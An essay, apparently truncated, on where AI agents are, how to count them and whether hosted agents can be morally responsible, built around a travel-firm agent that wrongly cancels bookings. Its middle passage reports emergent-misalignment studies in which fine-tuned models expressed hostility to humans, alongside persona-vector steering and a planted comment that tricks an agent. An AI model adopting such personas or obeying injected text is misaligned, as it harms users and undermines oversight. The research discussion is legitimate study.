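*Where Am I?* (Dennett, 1978) is about a man whose brain and body are in different places. The narrator, also called Dennett, agrees to recover a warhead stuck a mile under Tulsa, Oklahoma. Its radiation harms only brain tissue, so surgeons in Houston remove his brain, keep it alive in a vat and connect it to his body by radio. He names the brain Yorick and the body Hamlet. Standing in front of the vat, he tries but fails to think "here I am, in the vat".

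In "Where Am I?", Dennett rejects the idea that he is wherever his body is, because people who swapped brains would swap bodies too. But it seems just as wrong to say that he is in the vat with his brain when he is about to walk out to lunch. He imagines flying to California and robbing a bank. If Texas punished him by imprisoning his brain and leaving his body at liberty, he would consider himself a free man. Perhaps, then, he is wherever his point of view is, but points of view can mislead. Workers who handle dangerous materials with mechanical arms can feel as though they are inside the sealed chamber, though nobody thinks they travel there and back.

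In Daniel Dennett's story "Where Am I?", the narrator's brain is kept in Houston and controls his body by radio. When the radio links fail while his body is underground in Tulsa, he finds himself in Houston without a body. Months later he wakes with a new one and learns that technicians had built a computer copy of his brain, called Hubert, which receives the same signals as the original. A switch determines which of the two controls the body. When he flips it in the middle of a sentence, he keeps talking without a pause. But the brain and the computer later fall out of sync, and the one without control spends two weeks feeling everything the body does without being able to control any of it. When the narrator flips the switch again at the end of the story, that one takes over and starts shouting.

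If the body had robbed a bank during those two weeks, finding it would not be enough to punish only the robber, because imprisoning the body would also imprison the trapped passenger, who was innocent. No one could tell whether the robber was the brain or the computer, because the narrator had deliberately left the switch's positions unmarked.

Cloud-controlled robots are arranged much like this. Isola describes the model as a puppeteer that receives the robot's sensor data and sends back commands. Any robot with an internet connection could become one of the model's tools, perhaps with only a software update. Distance causes delays in both cases. Dennett's narrator can't follow a moving object with his eyes once his brain and body are more than a few miles apart, and cloud models are slower still because they need time to compute as well as to send signals. Isola adds that robots controlled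 by cloud models perform far worse than those with dedicated systems.

The differences matter more for whether the robot is the model's body. The narrator has one body at a time, and when he loses contact with it he loses his sight, hearing and movement. A hosted agent that loses its robot gets an error message and can continue with other tasks, such as booking flights. Control also changes more often than in the story, since a provider may move a conversation to different hardware or a different model. But the provider can record each change, which amounts to marking the story's switch.

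A project at the MIT Media Lab tried to make a machine more than a tool. Clarke, in *I Gave an AI a Body*, connected an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 to a grid of 900 pins that it could raise and lower by writing code. Clarke's only instruction to the agent was to discover who it was through this physical form. The agent first made the pins rise and fall slowly, as if breathing. Then it raised the outer ring of pins to find where it ended, and described having edges for the first time.

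The agent acted on the world through the pins, but its reports are weak evidence that it felt them to be its own. The instruction invited it to talk that way, and it had access to the display's code, so it could have worked out where the edges were without feeling anything. New movements took 30 to 45 seconds, mostly because of the model's thinking time, so the agent suggested building a stock of ready-made gestures. That suggestion is better evidence of functional ownership, because the agent was adapting its behaviour to the limits of its equipment. Clarke also set up a clone on a remote server to stay active whenever the display was switched off, and the original wrote it a letter about their shared identity. An agent that can continue in this way does not depend on the pins as an animal depends on its skin.

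### One model, a thousand robots

A model that controls a thousand robots could have a thousand bodies, one or none, depending on how the operator connects them. Suppose the operator starts a separate virtual instance for each robot. Each instance receives camera images from one robot and moves that robot's arms, so there are a thousand separate loops of sensing and acting. The model they share is a fixed set of weights and has no body in this sense. The instance controlling robot 418 receives no information about what happens to robot 417 unless someone passes it on.

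If a single instance controls them all and takes in all their sensor data, it is more natural to say that it has one scattered body. Dennett's narrator considers describing himself this way, and compares it to standing with one foot in Connecticut and the other in Rhode Island. Similarly, in the film *Her*, which Shanahan discusses, the AI Samantha is holding 8,316 other conversations and knows about all of them.

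None of these arrangements produces an organism, and ownership depends on how the controller treats the robots. If it scraps a damaged robot and connects to the next, as a firm would replace a printer, the thousand robots are tools and the controller has no body. If a hotel robot crushes a guest's suitcase, the guest can point to the robot but can't tell from that which instance was controlling it. Strawson's remark about souls applies almost literally here, and the guest needs the operator's records to identify the instance.

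### What a body contributes

The loop of sensing and acting matters most for agency, because an agent that never learned the results of its actions couldn't pursue a goal through setbacks. The loop has to be physical only if the task is physical, so an agent that carries suitcases needs motors, while one that manages reservations needs access to the reservations.

An agent needs to be alive only if agency requires self-maintenance, and even Barandiaran and colleagues, who hold that view, don't require an agent to be biological. Functional ownership helps an agent act well, because it has to distinguish the effects of its own commands from the effects of other copies' commands. Whether the agent also feels that a robot is its own is relevant to whether it is conscious, but it could steer the robot competently without that feeling.

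Occupying one bounded place, by contrast, contributes nothing to agency itself, since a burglar whom nobody ever finds has still committed a burglary. Being in one place helps others find and identify whoever acted, but records also make this possible if they link every action to one session and outlast that session. Someone has to keep the agent's records, however, whereas no one has to maintain the clerk's body. The record keeper will usually be the travel firm or the provider, either of which may be partly to blame for the 40 cancellations and may prefer that the records disappear.

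## Which part of the system would be the agent

A session log can tie the Garcia cancellation to one of the travel firm's three copies, but it can't show whether that copy is an agent in its own right or one of many places where a larger agent was at work. Philosophers call this the problem of individuation, or how to decide what counts as one agent and when it is the same agent again. Beckmann and Butlin split it into two questions. The first is whether three copies working at the same time are three agents or one. The second is whether the agent that cancels bookings at noon is the one that read the instructions at nine. For the clerk, we can answer both questions by identifying the clerk's body.

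Chalmers asks what users are talking to when they talk to a language model. Beckmann and Butlin list his five desiderata for an answer. The candidate should itself process the inputs and produce the outputs (interactivity). It should last through the conversation (persistence). Its apparent beliefs and desires should fit together (coherence) and match those a theory ascribes to it (faithfulness). It should also be a single system (unity). No candidate does well on all five. Those that last longest tend to be the least coherent, because a system that does more things for more people has more chances to contradict itself.

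### Weights and chips

The model is the candidate people usually name when they complain about an AI. It also helps explain behaviour that no single copy can explain. If all three copies mistook a father and daughter for one traveller, the cause is probably in the weights or instructions they share.

Chalmers rejects the model as the agent for three reasons. It is an abstract object, like a recipe, and could exist without any computer running it. It doesn't change during a conversation, whereas the thing the user is talking to seems to. And it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs and desires fits it. Counting only the model as it runs easily avoids the first objection. The third is harder to avoid, because while the travel firm's agent is trying to cancel the Garcia booking, another company's agent may be using the same weights to save it. Nobody could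 predict much about an entity by ascribing both aims to it.

A physical instance is at least a concrete thing, and it does the processing, so it scores well on interactivity. But a conversation can move between servers, so the same chips may not handle all of it, and a chip that serves many customers at once is no more coherent than the model. The philosopher Derek Shiller, whom Beckmann and Butlin discuss, attributes the problem to starting with the hardware. If we look for a piece of hardware that is organised like a mind, we find none that matches one conversation. He thinks it more promising to start with the pattern of activity and accept whatever hardware carries it.

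### Following the conversation

This pattern is the virtual instance, the model as it runs in one conversation or task. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* retells a comparison Chalmers uses to defend the reality of virtual instances. An Amazon shopping cart runs on many machines around the world, yet shoppers put things in it and find them there later. The cart is a real virtual object, and it lasts even though no single machine contains it.

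The comparison with an online shopping cart shows that something can be spread across data centres and still be real, but it doesn't show that the thing is an agent. A cart only has to hold a list, which the shop's software maintains. A clerk who remembers which bookings to leave alone does more, because the memory affects what the clerk does next.

Model switching is a bigger problem for the virtual instance than hardware is. If a router sends a hard question to a second model, one virtual instance ends and another begins, although the user notices no change. Chalmers therefore prefers the thread. He writes, in a passage Congdon quotes, that one instance is the successor of another if it receives the other's conversational history, including the latest exchange, as context. He describes this link as roughly one of memory.

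Chalmers compares the choice to one raised by the television series *Severance*, in which some employees have separate personalities for work and for home. Each of these employees is one person under a theory that ties a person to the body, but two under a psychological theory, which ties a person to memories and desires. He leans towards the psychological theory for both humans and AI, and if he is right, a human body doesn't guarantee a single agent.

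Congdon argues that if threads exist at all, each lasts for about one token. An engineer could switch between GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet at every token, and Congdon expects the text would still make sense, though he hasn't tried it. Threads that short would be useless for deciding who cancelled a booking, since even a short tool call takes several tokens. His other example is less convincing. He says that when GPT-5 answers one message with its fast model and the next with its reasoning model, the conversation contains two threads. Chalmers's definition implies that it contains one, because the second model receives the history and so continues the same thread.

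Long jobs raise a different difficulty, because when the harness compacts a session, the next instance receives a summary instead of the full history. The definition doesn't specify how much of that history an instance needs to continue the thread. If the summary omits the warning about group bookings, the next instance continues the thread only in a weaker sense.

Even information that the system has kept may not guide it when it acts. Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, treat an agent's identity as a set of ingredients, such as its role, its goals and its constraints. An ingredient is active at a step only if it can affect the next call to the model. Writing g₁ to gₖ for the ingredients, they distinguish two conditions over a stretch of steps:

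Occurrence: for every gᵢ there is some step at which gᵢ is active.

Co-instantiation: there is some step at which g₁, g₂, … and gₖ are all active.

The second condition implies the first, but not the reverse. Suppose the reservations agent's ingredients are that it works for the travel firm, cancels only duplicates and leaves group bookings alone. If its software loads a different one at each of three steps, the agent can correctly answer a question about each without ever having all three loaded when it chooses what to cancel. Perrier and Bennett propose measuring how often each condition holds. A firm can easily improve the second score by putting all three rules in the system message, which the model receives at every call. Otherwise, a thread might run all day with its rules loaded only some of the time.

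### The doctor with good notes

In *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025), the philosopher Jonathan Birch calls users' impression of a lasting companion or assistant throughout a conversation the "persisting interlocutor illusion". *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) quotes his main argument, which is that each step of a conversation is a separate processing event. A data centre in Vancouver may handle one step, another in Virginia the next and another in Texas the one after that, so ten exchanges may involve ten implementations of the model. Birch allows that there could be some mental state within a single step, but he denies that the steps add up to somebody.

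Birch compares this to changes in British medicine. Patients used to see the same family doctor each time, and now they often see a different one, who reads the notes. If a doctor promised to write transcripts so full that the next doctor would count as the same person, no patient would accept that. Birch concludes that a transcript can't make several interlocutors into one either.

The usual reply comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagined a teletransporter that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact replica on Mars. If a person has to keep enough of the same matter to survive, the traveller has died. Parfit thought that what matters is preserved, because the replica has the traveller's memories, intentions and character. He called two people psychologically connected if there are direct links between them, such as when one remembers the other's experience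 or carries out the other's earlier intention. They are psychologically continuous if overlapping chains of such links join them. Relation R is connectedness or continuity with the right kind of cause, and Parfit thought any cause would do, including the teletransporter.

*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* applies this to chatbots and unfairly concludes that Birch needs the physical theory to be the only one available. Birch also considers psychological theories and says a chatbot has too little continuity to satisfy any reasonable version. On his view, a model may rebuild beliefs and desires at each step from the conversation so far, but its internal state at one step does too little to determine its state at the next.

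The essay has a better answer to the doctor comparison. A new doctor differs from the old one in training, temperament and alertness, none of which the notes record, whereas a second server running the same model has the same weights, and the text is the model's entire input. The second server is more like a doctor with exactly the old doctor's brain and history of experience. Keeling and Street agree that such a duplicate would be psychologically continuous with the first doctor. Random sampling doesn't break this continuity either. Someone who lists possible activities, gives a walk a one-in-ten chance, draws "walk" from a hat and goes out is still acting on their own list.

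This reply works for two servers running the same model, but it doesn't establish identity. Two duplicate doctors could read the same notes at the same time, and each would be continuous with the original. Parfit accepted this consequence because he thought relation R could matter without being identity. Identifying a particular later instance as the one that cancelled the Garcia booking requires a further rule for cases where a thread divides.

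### Characters as real patterns

Keeling and Street also object to Birch's assumption that if a character the user talks to, such as the helpful assistant, had a mind, that mind would be inside the model that produces the character. They think the character exists in the conversation, where the user and the model each keep track of what the other seems to want. If so, replacing the model needn't end the character, provided that the new model can keep playing the character, just as several men in turn are the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*.

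The argument rests on Dennett's idea of a real pattern. A pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of some data than listing every detail. For example, in the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid of cells, it is easier to say that a shape called a "glider" is moving diagonally than to list which cells are on. On this view, something has beliefs and desires if ascribing them to it gives the most efficient, accurate and robust predictions of what it does.

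The usefulness of attributing a mind to a character isn't enough to show that it has one, though. Keeling and Street imagine two friends playing Dungeons and Dragons, one as a Ruthless Queen and the other as Cadenza the Bard. We can predict the Queen's next move from her love of order, but also from her player's beliefs about the Queen and wish to keep the game going. The players' minds also explain what happens when somebody breaks character, so there is no need to suppose that the characters have minds too. The same would be true of a chatbot's assistant character if a second mind inside the model were playing it. Keeling and Street doubt that there is such a mind, citing evidence that when trained models produce text outside the user-assistant dialogue format, it makes no psychological sense.

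The character also isn't only in the user's head, because two people who predict whether a chatbot will refuse a request can find out who was right. This makes it different from Wilson, the volleyball that Tom Hanks's character befriends in *Cast Away*. If someone else joined him on the island and they made different predictions about what Wilson would do, nothing about the ball would lead them to agree.

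The reservations agent passes that test. Two employees can bet on whether it will cancel the booking of a father and daughter, then check the log to see who was right. But a ten-line script that deletes matching surnames would also pass, and nobody needs to ascribe desires to it. Keeling and Street concede something similar about a chatbot told only to be a pirate, since the instruction explains the "arrr" without any psychology. So their case is good for an agent that negotiates with airlines all morning but weak for one that only matches names. They also assume, without trying to prove it, interpretationism, the theory that being predictable in this way is all there is to having a mind.

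### What the model carries forward

Beckmann and Butlin answer Birch by appealing to the model's internal workings. They argue that the 64,000 channels behind a single Llama 3 70B prediction, which they call attention streams, carry far richer connections than a transcript could.

An example of what the streams carry is more persuasive than the number. Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote one ending in "starving rabbit". A feature representing "rabbit" was active at the line break, before Claude wrote the new line. Attention carried the feature forward, and it steered the choice of words towards that ending. The feature is much like an intention, because it exists before the act and helps bring it about.

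When a conversation moves to another server and the same model recomputes the keys and values there, it arrives at nearly the same internal states. Beckmann and Butlin leave two readings open. Either each server hosts a new virtual instance, which begins by repeating its predecessor's history, or there is one instance whose states stop and later return. Copying the stored keys and values to the new server instead would avoid the problem.

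Recomputation also shows a limit to their answer. If the new server can rebuild the streams from the transcript and the weights, then those two together determine everything in the streams. Birch was right about what passes from one step to the next but wrong to call it thin, because a model with the same weights can recover much more from the text than a stranger can from a patient's notes.

A different model can't recover as much. Given only "His hunger", it might form its own plan and write that the hunger "grew into a lifelong habit". Beckmann and Butlin think this wholesale replacement of inner states suggests that the conversation has involved two minds, one after the other, so they prefer the virtual instance to Chalmers's thread. How much is lost depends on how much the first model wrote down. Switching models may erase the reservations agent's unstated decision to check the group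 bookings last, but the new model can follow a numbered plan left in the session. Agents often write out their plans in long jobs, so the two views differ less there than the rhyming example suggests.

### Characters that come back

Virtual instances and threads share a weakness, because a model's character can change within a single conversation. Congdon points out that when a user tells a model to act as a villain, its apparent beliefs reverse at once. Persona-based views use such changes to mark where one agent ends and another begins.

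For years the main objection was that a model's characters are too numerous and fleeting to count as the agent. Recent experiments have made some of them look more substantial. Jan Betley was training a model on insecure code for another project when he asked it about its values, and it said it was misaligned. His team then trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model began expressing hostility to humans and recommending violence in conversations unrelated to programming. Models trained on secure code did not do this. Researchers call the effect emergent misalignment. In a similar experiment, after a model learned to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files, it named Hitler as a dinner guest.

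A few thousand lines of bad code can't have taught the model opinions about dinner guests, so the material for them must already have been in its weights. Beckmann and Butlin use persona vectors to explain how training on the code brought this material out. These vectors are directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. Chen and colleagues found them by comparing a model's activity when it was prompted to show a trait with its activity when it was prompted to suppress that trait. Adding the "evil" vector made the model behave badly, and subtracting it reduced the bad behaviour. Gilg and colleagues found that even a model's preferences depend on its persona. Activity along one vector, which tracks how much a model likes a task, is weak for writing a phishing email when the model is the assistant and strong when it has the evil persona.

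Lu and colleagues mapped the characters more broadly by having three open models play 275 roles, from librarian to ghost, and recording the average activity for each. It took four dimensions to explain 70 per cent of the variation between roles in one model and 19 in another. The main dimension ran from roles like the ordinary assistant to strange ones. A conversation that coaxed a model into describing its own consciousness moved it steadily away from the assistant's end. Chalmers uses the name Aura for the kind of companion that users report meeting after such conversations. When Lu and colleagues stopped the model from drifting, the Aura-like behaviour disappeared.

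Beckmann and Butlin then tested how a persona lasts from one reply to the next. In an Aura conversation with the open model Qwen 3 32B, they altered the stored keys and values only at the positions of the model's earlier replies, making them more like the assistant's, and left the transcript unchanged. When asked ten times who it was, the unaltered model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and the altered one always called itself a language model. The persona thus persists at least partly because the model attends to its own past states.

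On the instance-persona view, an agent is the part of a virtual instance that has one persona, so a conversation that drifts from the assistant to Aura contains two agents. On the model-persona view, an agent is the machinery in a running model that produces a given persona, wherever that machinery is running, so a user who lost an account and got the same model to produce Aura again would have found the same Aura. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to the series *Pantheon*, in which captors run many copies of an uploaded engineer called Chanda and wipe the copies' memories daily. The copies know nothing of one another, yet viewers readily think of each as Chanda.

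Memory is a problem for the instance-persona view. A new persona has access to everything earlier in the conversation, so a change of persona may be a change in one agent's character rather than the arrival of a new agent. Phineas Gage, a railway worker, became impulsive and difficult after an iron rod went through his brain, but he kept his memories, and most people think he was the same man with a changed character. Another of Beckmann and Butlin's experiments suggests that the persona isn't active while the model reads the user's messages. If tool results work the same way, the reservations agent would cease to exist each time it read a list of bookings. Beckmann and Butlin avoid this by saying that the persona remains as long as the model is ready to return to it.

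Keeling and Street think a character can survive gradual change, as a child remains the same person while growing up, but that a jailbreak that transforms it suddenly may replace it with a different character.

The model-persona view has the opposite problem, since no memories or intentions connect the assistant in one conversation to the assistant in the next. One copy might believe that the Garcias are one traveller while another believes that they are two. Beckmann and Butlin reply that an agent with many branches could hold different beliefs in each, as a person does at different times. The view also requires personas to have definite boundaries. The evidence that they do is only partial and comes largely from smaller open models, and the mapping of roles comes from a single study. If developers trained away every persona except the assistant, there would be one agent per model, which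 is the view Chalmers rejected at the start.

### Counting the travel firm's agents

If no model or character changed while the travel firm's three copies were at work, the views give these counts:

| What counts as the agent | Number of agents | What could change the number |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One, which also works for other companies | A switch of model |
| Physical instance | Probably many, each shared with other customers | A change of hardware |
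| Virtual instance | Three | A switch of model or, on one reading, a change of server |
| Thread | Three | A thread that divides |
| Instance-persona | Three | A change of character or model |
| Model-persona | One, which also works for other companies | A change of character or model |
| Nothing that lasts (Birch) | None | Nothing |

Views that give the same number of agents in one case can give different numbers in another. Suppose the copies cancelled 18, 12 and 10 of the valid bookings, and a safety check moved the second copy to another model after its first five. If agents are threads, there are still three, responsible in the causal sense for 18, 12 and 10 cancellations. If they are virtual instances, there are four, responsible for 18, 5, 7 and 10. If they are models, there are two, responsible for 33 and 7. If they are personas, a traveller whose planted comment tricked one copy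 into cancelling a booking would not add to the count, because that copy would still have the persona of a helpful assistant.

There may be no single right number of agents, just as a librarian can correctly count a library's books by title or by volume. Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026), in *Counting (on) large language models*, argue that much of the literature assumes an answer about identity without a framework for counting, and they propose four levels. Beckmann and Butlin interpret them as saying that the right level depends on the context, and think it possible that no single solution will prove clearly correct. Shanahan's view that a chatbot's "I" refers to different things in different sentences also suggests that there may be no single answer.

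Asking the model wouldn't settle which part of the system is the agent. Language models may have conceptions of their own identity, a possibility that *The Artificial Self* (Douglas et al., 2026) explores. Leonard Dung and Christopher Register argue that the boundaries of an individual should follow a model's concern for its own welfare, if it has any. That may be the right test for deciding whose welfare to protect, but it is a poor one for deciding who acted. A clerk who cancelled the bookings during a night shift still did so, even if the clerk sincerely believes that someone else worked that shift.

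The travel firm needs the thread to find out why a particular group booking disappeared, because the thread contains what that copy had read and what it did next. The firm needs to look at the model and the instructions to stop the same thing happening tomorrow, because tomorrow's copies will share them. It can count agents by thread for the first purpose and by model and instructions for the second, without either count being false.

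Even if the right way to count agents depends on the purpose, the firm shouldn't get to choose whichever count suits it. If each thread is an agent, the agents that cancelled the 40 bookings had finished before the first traveller phoned. If the agent is the model or persona, it is still working and has made correct bookings for years. A firm that advertises that long record can't fairly switch to counting threads when customers ask what happened to the agent that stranded them.

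## Whether a hosted agent can be morally responsible

Customers who trusted the travel firm's agent because of its record may also want to blame it when it strands them. Blame is fitting only if the agent is morally responsible. Philosophers usually set three conditions for moral responsibility: the agent must have controlled what it did, known what it was doing, and been able to recognise reasons and act on them. If somebody pushes a clerk onto the keyboard, the clerk doesn't control the resulting cancellation. A clerk working from a list that a colleague has falsified doesn't know what they are really doing, and a toddler who presses the same key can't yet weigh reasons.

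### Control, knowledge and reasons

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue in their influential book *Responsibility and Control* (1998) that people can be responsible for an action even if they couldn't have avoided it. For example, suppose a learner driver turns right in a car with two sets of controls. If she had tried to turn left, her instructor would have forced the car to the right. She is still responsible for the turn because she steered the car herself. Fischer and Ravizza call this kind of control guidance control. It requires the process behind the action to respond to reasons and to be the person's own.

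The travel firm can stop its agent at any moment, but this doesn't remove the agent's guidance control, just as an instructor's pedals don't remove a learner driver's. The copies' own processing picked out the 40 valid bookings. The employee who approved the batch also had control over what happened, so control could lie with both the agent and the employee.

Fischer and Ravizza set a stricter requirement for recognising reasons than for acting on them. A responsible person must recognise reasons, including moral ones, in a pattern that others can understand, but it is enough that some reason would have led the person to act differently. Weak-willed people can therefore be blamed for what they do. A clerk who knows he should check the group bookings but leaves early is still responsible if, say, the threat of losing his job would have kept him at his desk.

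In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities: noticing morally relevant facts, treating them as reasons, and changing one's decisions accordingly. Someone might notice that a shortcut home would injure a bystander but not treat this as a reason against taking it.

The firm can test its agent for these abilities in a way that it could never test a clerk. It can restore a session to the point just before a cancellation, add a note that the passengers are going to a funeral, and run that step a hundred times. If the agent stops to ask a manager in 90 of the runs, it may be responding to a moral reason. The firm can check this by repeating the test with a note that the passengers like jazz. If the agent still stops in 85 runs, it is probably reacting to any extra sentence.

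The knowledge required for moral responsibility covers right and wrong as well as the facts of the case. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, give the example of a bear that takes food from campers. Nobody blames the bear, because it isn't subject to moral requirements. A language model can explain why stranding a family is wrong, so it knows more about right and wrong than the bear does, at least judging by what it can say.

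Hosted agents are worse at knowing the facts of their own situation. If compaction dropped the warning about group bookings, the copy that cancelled one wasn't at fault for not knowing about the warning. If the booking records gave the two Garcias different dates of birth, the copy had the information it needed, and its mistake is harder to excuse.

### Aims that somebody else chose

Fischer and Ravizza's other requirement, that the process be the agent's own, is harder for a hosted agent to meet, because its aims come from its training, its system message and its user. But people don't choose the genes and upbringing that form their characters either, so if responsibility required them to have made their own characters, no one would be responsible for anything.

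An agent's training is much like an upbringing, but the system message and the user's request are more like a manager's orders than like a character. A clerk who obeys an order to defraud a customer is to blame for obeying it, and language models, like clerks, do refuse some requests.

Formosa and colleagues write that current AI systems resemble people who grew up under strong oppressive socialisation, because others impose the systems' "values" through training and the systems can't critically revise them. Someone brought up to believe that she must always obey may sincerely endorse that belief, yet many philosophers doubt that her endorsement makes it her own. Children with more ordinary upbringings argue with their parents and sometimes reject what they learned. A hosted agent can also criticise its instructions, but the criticism is lost when the session ends unless something saves it.

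This comparison doesn't rule out responsibility, though. An oppressive upbringing may reduce the blame people deserve, but they usually remain responsible for much of what they do. Even Véliz, who denies in *Moral zombies* (2021) that algorithms are moral agents, accepts that enslaved people can be morally responsible although others violate their right to self-determination.

Fischer and Ravizza's explanation of how a process becomes someone's own is a bigger problem for the hosted agent. As children grow up, they come to see themselves as the source of what they do and as fair targets for other people's anger and gratitude. They have to reach this view through evidence, such as years of being scolded and thanked, so a view implanted by a scientist wouldn't count. An agent that writes "I take full responsibility" because a developer trained it on apologies resembles a person with an implanted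 view. An agent with a long memory of its own mistakes and their effects on customers would have a better claim to responsibility.

### Mindless morality and its critics

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, set a much lower standard, which requires no mind, feelings or free will. They hold that whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features an observer chooses to track. At that level, it must be able to respond to stimuli, change its state without a stimulus, and change the rules by which its state changes. It is a moral agent if it can also do good or evil. The observer sets a threshold, and the agent is evil if any of its actions violates that threshold. If the travel firm tracks only cancellations and sets the threshold at no valid bookings lost, its agent became evil when it first cancelled a valid booking.

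Whether a hosted agent appears able to change its own rules depends on the level at which it is observed. The weights don't change while the agent works, so an observer who tracks only the weights sees no such ability. Tracking the session and its memory files reveals new rules whenever the agent writes down a lesson for next time.

The strongest reply is that this is a theory of accountability, not responsibility. As Véliz explains, Floridi and Sanders themselves call an agent "accountable" for good or evil if it is the source, but "responsible" only if it also has the right intentional states. The stranded travellers already know that the agent cancelled their flights and that this was bad. They want to know whether it deserves blame. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) adds that Floridi and Sanders did not explore in depth whether a program could rewrite itself so much that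 its designer would no longer be responsible for it.

In *Computer systems*, Johnson (2006) defends the stricter view that computers are part of morality but are not moral agents. She sets five conditions for an action: an agent whose mental states include an intention to act, an outward event, a causal link from those states to the event, an effect, and someone whom the effect can help or harm. She thinks computers meet all but the first, because an intention to act comes from freedom, which computers lack. To show what freedom adds, she imagines two men who have the same beliefs and desires about a woman, each with a gun within reach. Only one shoots, because only he freely forms the intention to do it.

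Johnson says that designer, artefact and user act together, so she doesn't conclude that computers are morally neutral. When a landmine kills a child years after a battle, for example, neither its designer nor the soldiers who laid it meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why it was there and why it exploded. She says that designer, artefact and user also act together when the artefact is a program that learns. People who release a program they don't fully understand are taking a risk.

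Her argument from freedom is weaker than her account of shared action. She calls human freedom mysterious and admits that we cannot know whether a computer's unpredictability is like ours in the morally relevant way. This justifies doubt about whether computers can be moral agents, but not her conclusion that they never can be. The travel firm's copies can also differ as John and Jack do, since random sampling can make one copy cancel a doubtful booking that the others keep, but that difference is not freedom. If John's choice is more than a random draw, Fischer and Ravizza would say that his responsiveness to reasons makes it so.

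Véliz instead excludes machines because they don't feel anything. She argues that moral agents act for moral reasons, that doing so requires valuing things, and that valuing requires feeling. Her "moral zombie" is an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. If you ask it to get off your foot because it is hurting you, it moves, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to your reason, since it has never felt pain.

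Véliz also writes that nobody can persuade an algorithm, only program it. That fits her example of software that finds vulnerable people to target with advertisements for poor-quality colleges, but it fits the reservations agent less well, because an employee can change what the agent does by explaining that the Garcias are father and daughter. She could reply that the explanation only works as another instruction, because the agent doesn't care about the Garcias.

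Semler offers the best reply to Véliz. Suppose a zombie has hurt someone, knows that this was wrong, can explain why, and offers compensation. It is hard to see why it would also need to know how pain feels to be held responsible. People understand that it is wrong to hurt an octopus, although they can't imagine what an octopus feels. Véliz answers that a moral agent needs only some experience of pleasure and pain, which these people have. Semler concedes that nothing that exists has moral understanding without consciousness, so the argument is partly speculative. The argument makes a responsible but unfeeling agent conceivable, but it doesn't show that the reservations agent is one.

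Feeling may also matter to the purpose of blame. *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* argues that it is rational to praise or censure only beings that can feel emotions such as pride and shame. This is persuasive if blame is meant to make someone feel bad, but less so if it is meant to get an explanation or a change in behaviour.

Véliz also worries that companies may escape blame if people start blaming algorithms, which is the practical concern behind the charge of "agency washing". That risk is a reason to keep blaming the companies, but it doesn't show that the agent is blameless.

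Formosa and colleagues take a position between these views by separating three kinds of agency. A basic agent adjusts its behaviour to pursue goals, as a bacterium does. An autonomous agent also has its own values, can reflect on them critically, and has worthwhile options. A moral agent can guide its behaviour by moral requirements. They argue that current AI lacks even basic agency because it pursues objectives that people set for it. However, they do not rule out that a future system could be a limited moral agent without being conscious.

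Formosa and colleagues use three toasters to illustrate when a machine could be a moral agent. One burns your hand, and another has a warning light because its designer thought about burns. The third, which is imaginary, turns on its light because it has worked out that it ought to warn you. A machine like the third could count as a limited moral agent if it could reason this way across many new situations. It might be able to do wrong without being able to be wronged, since Formosa and colleagues suspect that only conscious beings can be wronged.

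But people would have set the future system's goals too. If that rules out basic agency in today's systems, it should also rule it out in the imaginary toaster. Otherwise, a hosted agent that weighs a firm's instructions against a traveller's interests may already have some of the toaster's agency. Formosa and colleagues would reply that this weighing may only be sophisticated pattern matching.

### What a company has

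None of these arguments depends much on whether an agent has a single body, and companies are a good reason to think that responsibility doesn't either. Courtenage notes in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* (2023) that people generally think of companies as moral agents, even though a company is spread over many offices and employees.

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can be responsible in its own right. It must face a morally significant choice, be able to judge the options, and control which one it takes. One might object that the group's judgments are really just its members' judgments. List and Pettit answer with examples like the following, in which a firm's directors agree that the agent should cancel bookings unchecked only if it is accurate and its mistakes are cheap to fix:

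| | Is it accurate? | Are mistakes cheap to fix? | Should it work unchecked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the firm's rule is to vote on each reason and adopt the conclusion that follows, it will let the agent work unchecked, even though two of the three directors think it shouldn't. If the result is a disaster, blaming only the individual directors would overlook the firm's way of deciding, which was also at fault.

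List (2021) compares AI systems to companies, as both are non-human agents that pursue goals and affect society. He tentatively argues that an AI system could also be a responsible moral agent under certain conditions. He thinks a stronger moral status might be justified if such systems became conscious, but calls that very hypothetical.

However, a company has several things that the reservations agent lacks, most importantly people. Semler points out that a company isn't conscious but its members are. When customers complain, someone in the company can understand what it is like to be stranded and persuade the others to change the policy. *Tool or Colleague?*, a 2026 essay against personhood for AI, reports that the legal scholar Lawrence Solum rejected companies as a model for AI rights partly because companies still depend on human beings. So companies are a good counterexample to the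 claim that responsibility requires a single body, but not to Véliz's claim that it requires feeling.

A company can also rewrite its own rules after a mistake, and it can authorise someone to speak for it. The travel firm's agent can't change its weights, and the firm decides what the agent's instructions say and whether to keep its memory files. Engineers could make an agent more like a company by giving it more control over these things, but it would still have no human members.

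For now, it may be better to think of the agent as part of the company. The company decides, through its directors and rules, to let the agent cancel bookings, and the agent carries out this policy much as a department would. The company can then be responsible for the 40 cancellations even if the agent can't be morally responsible for anything.

### Copied, wiped or moved to a new model

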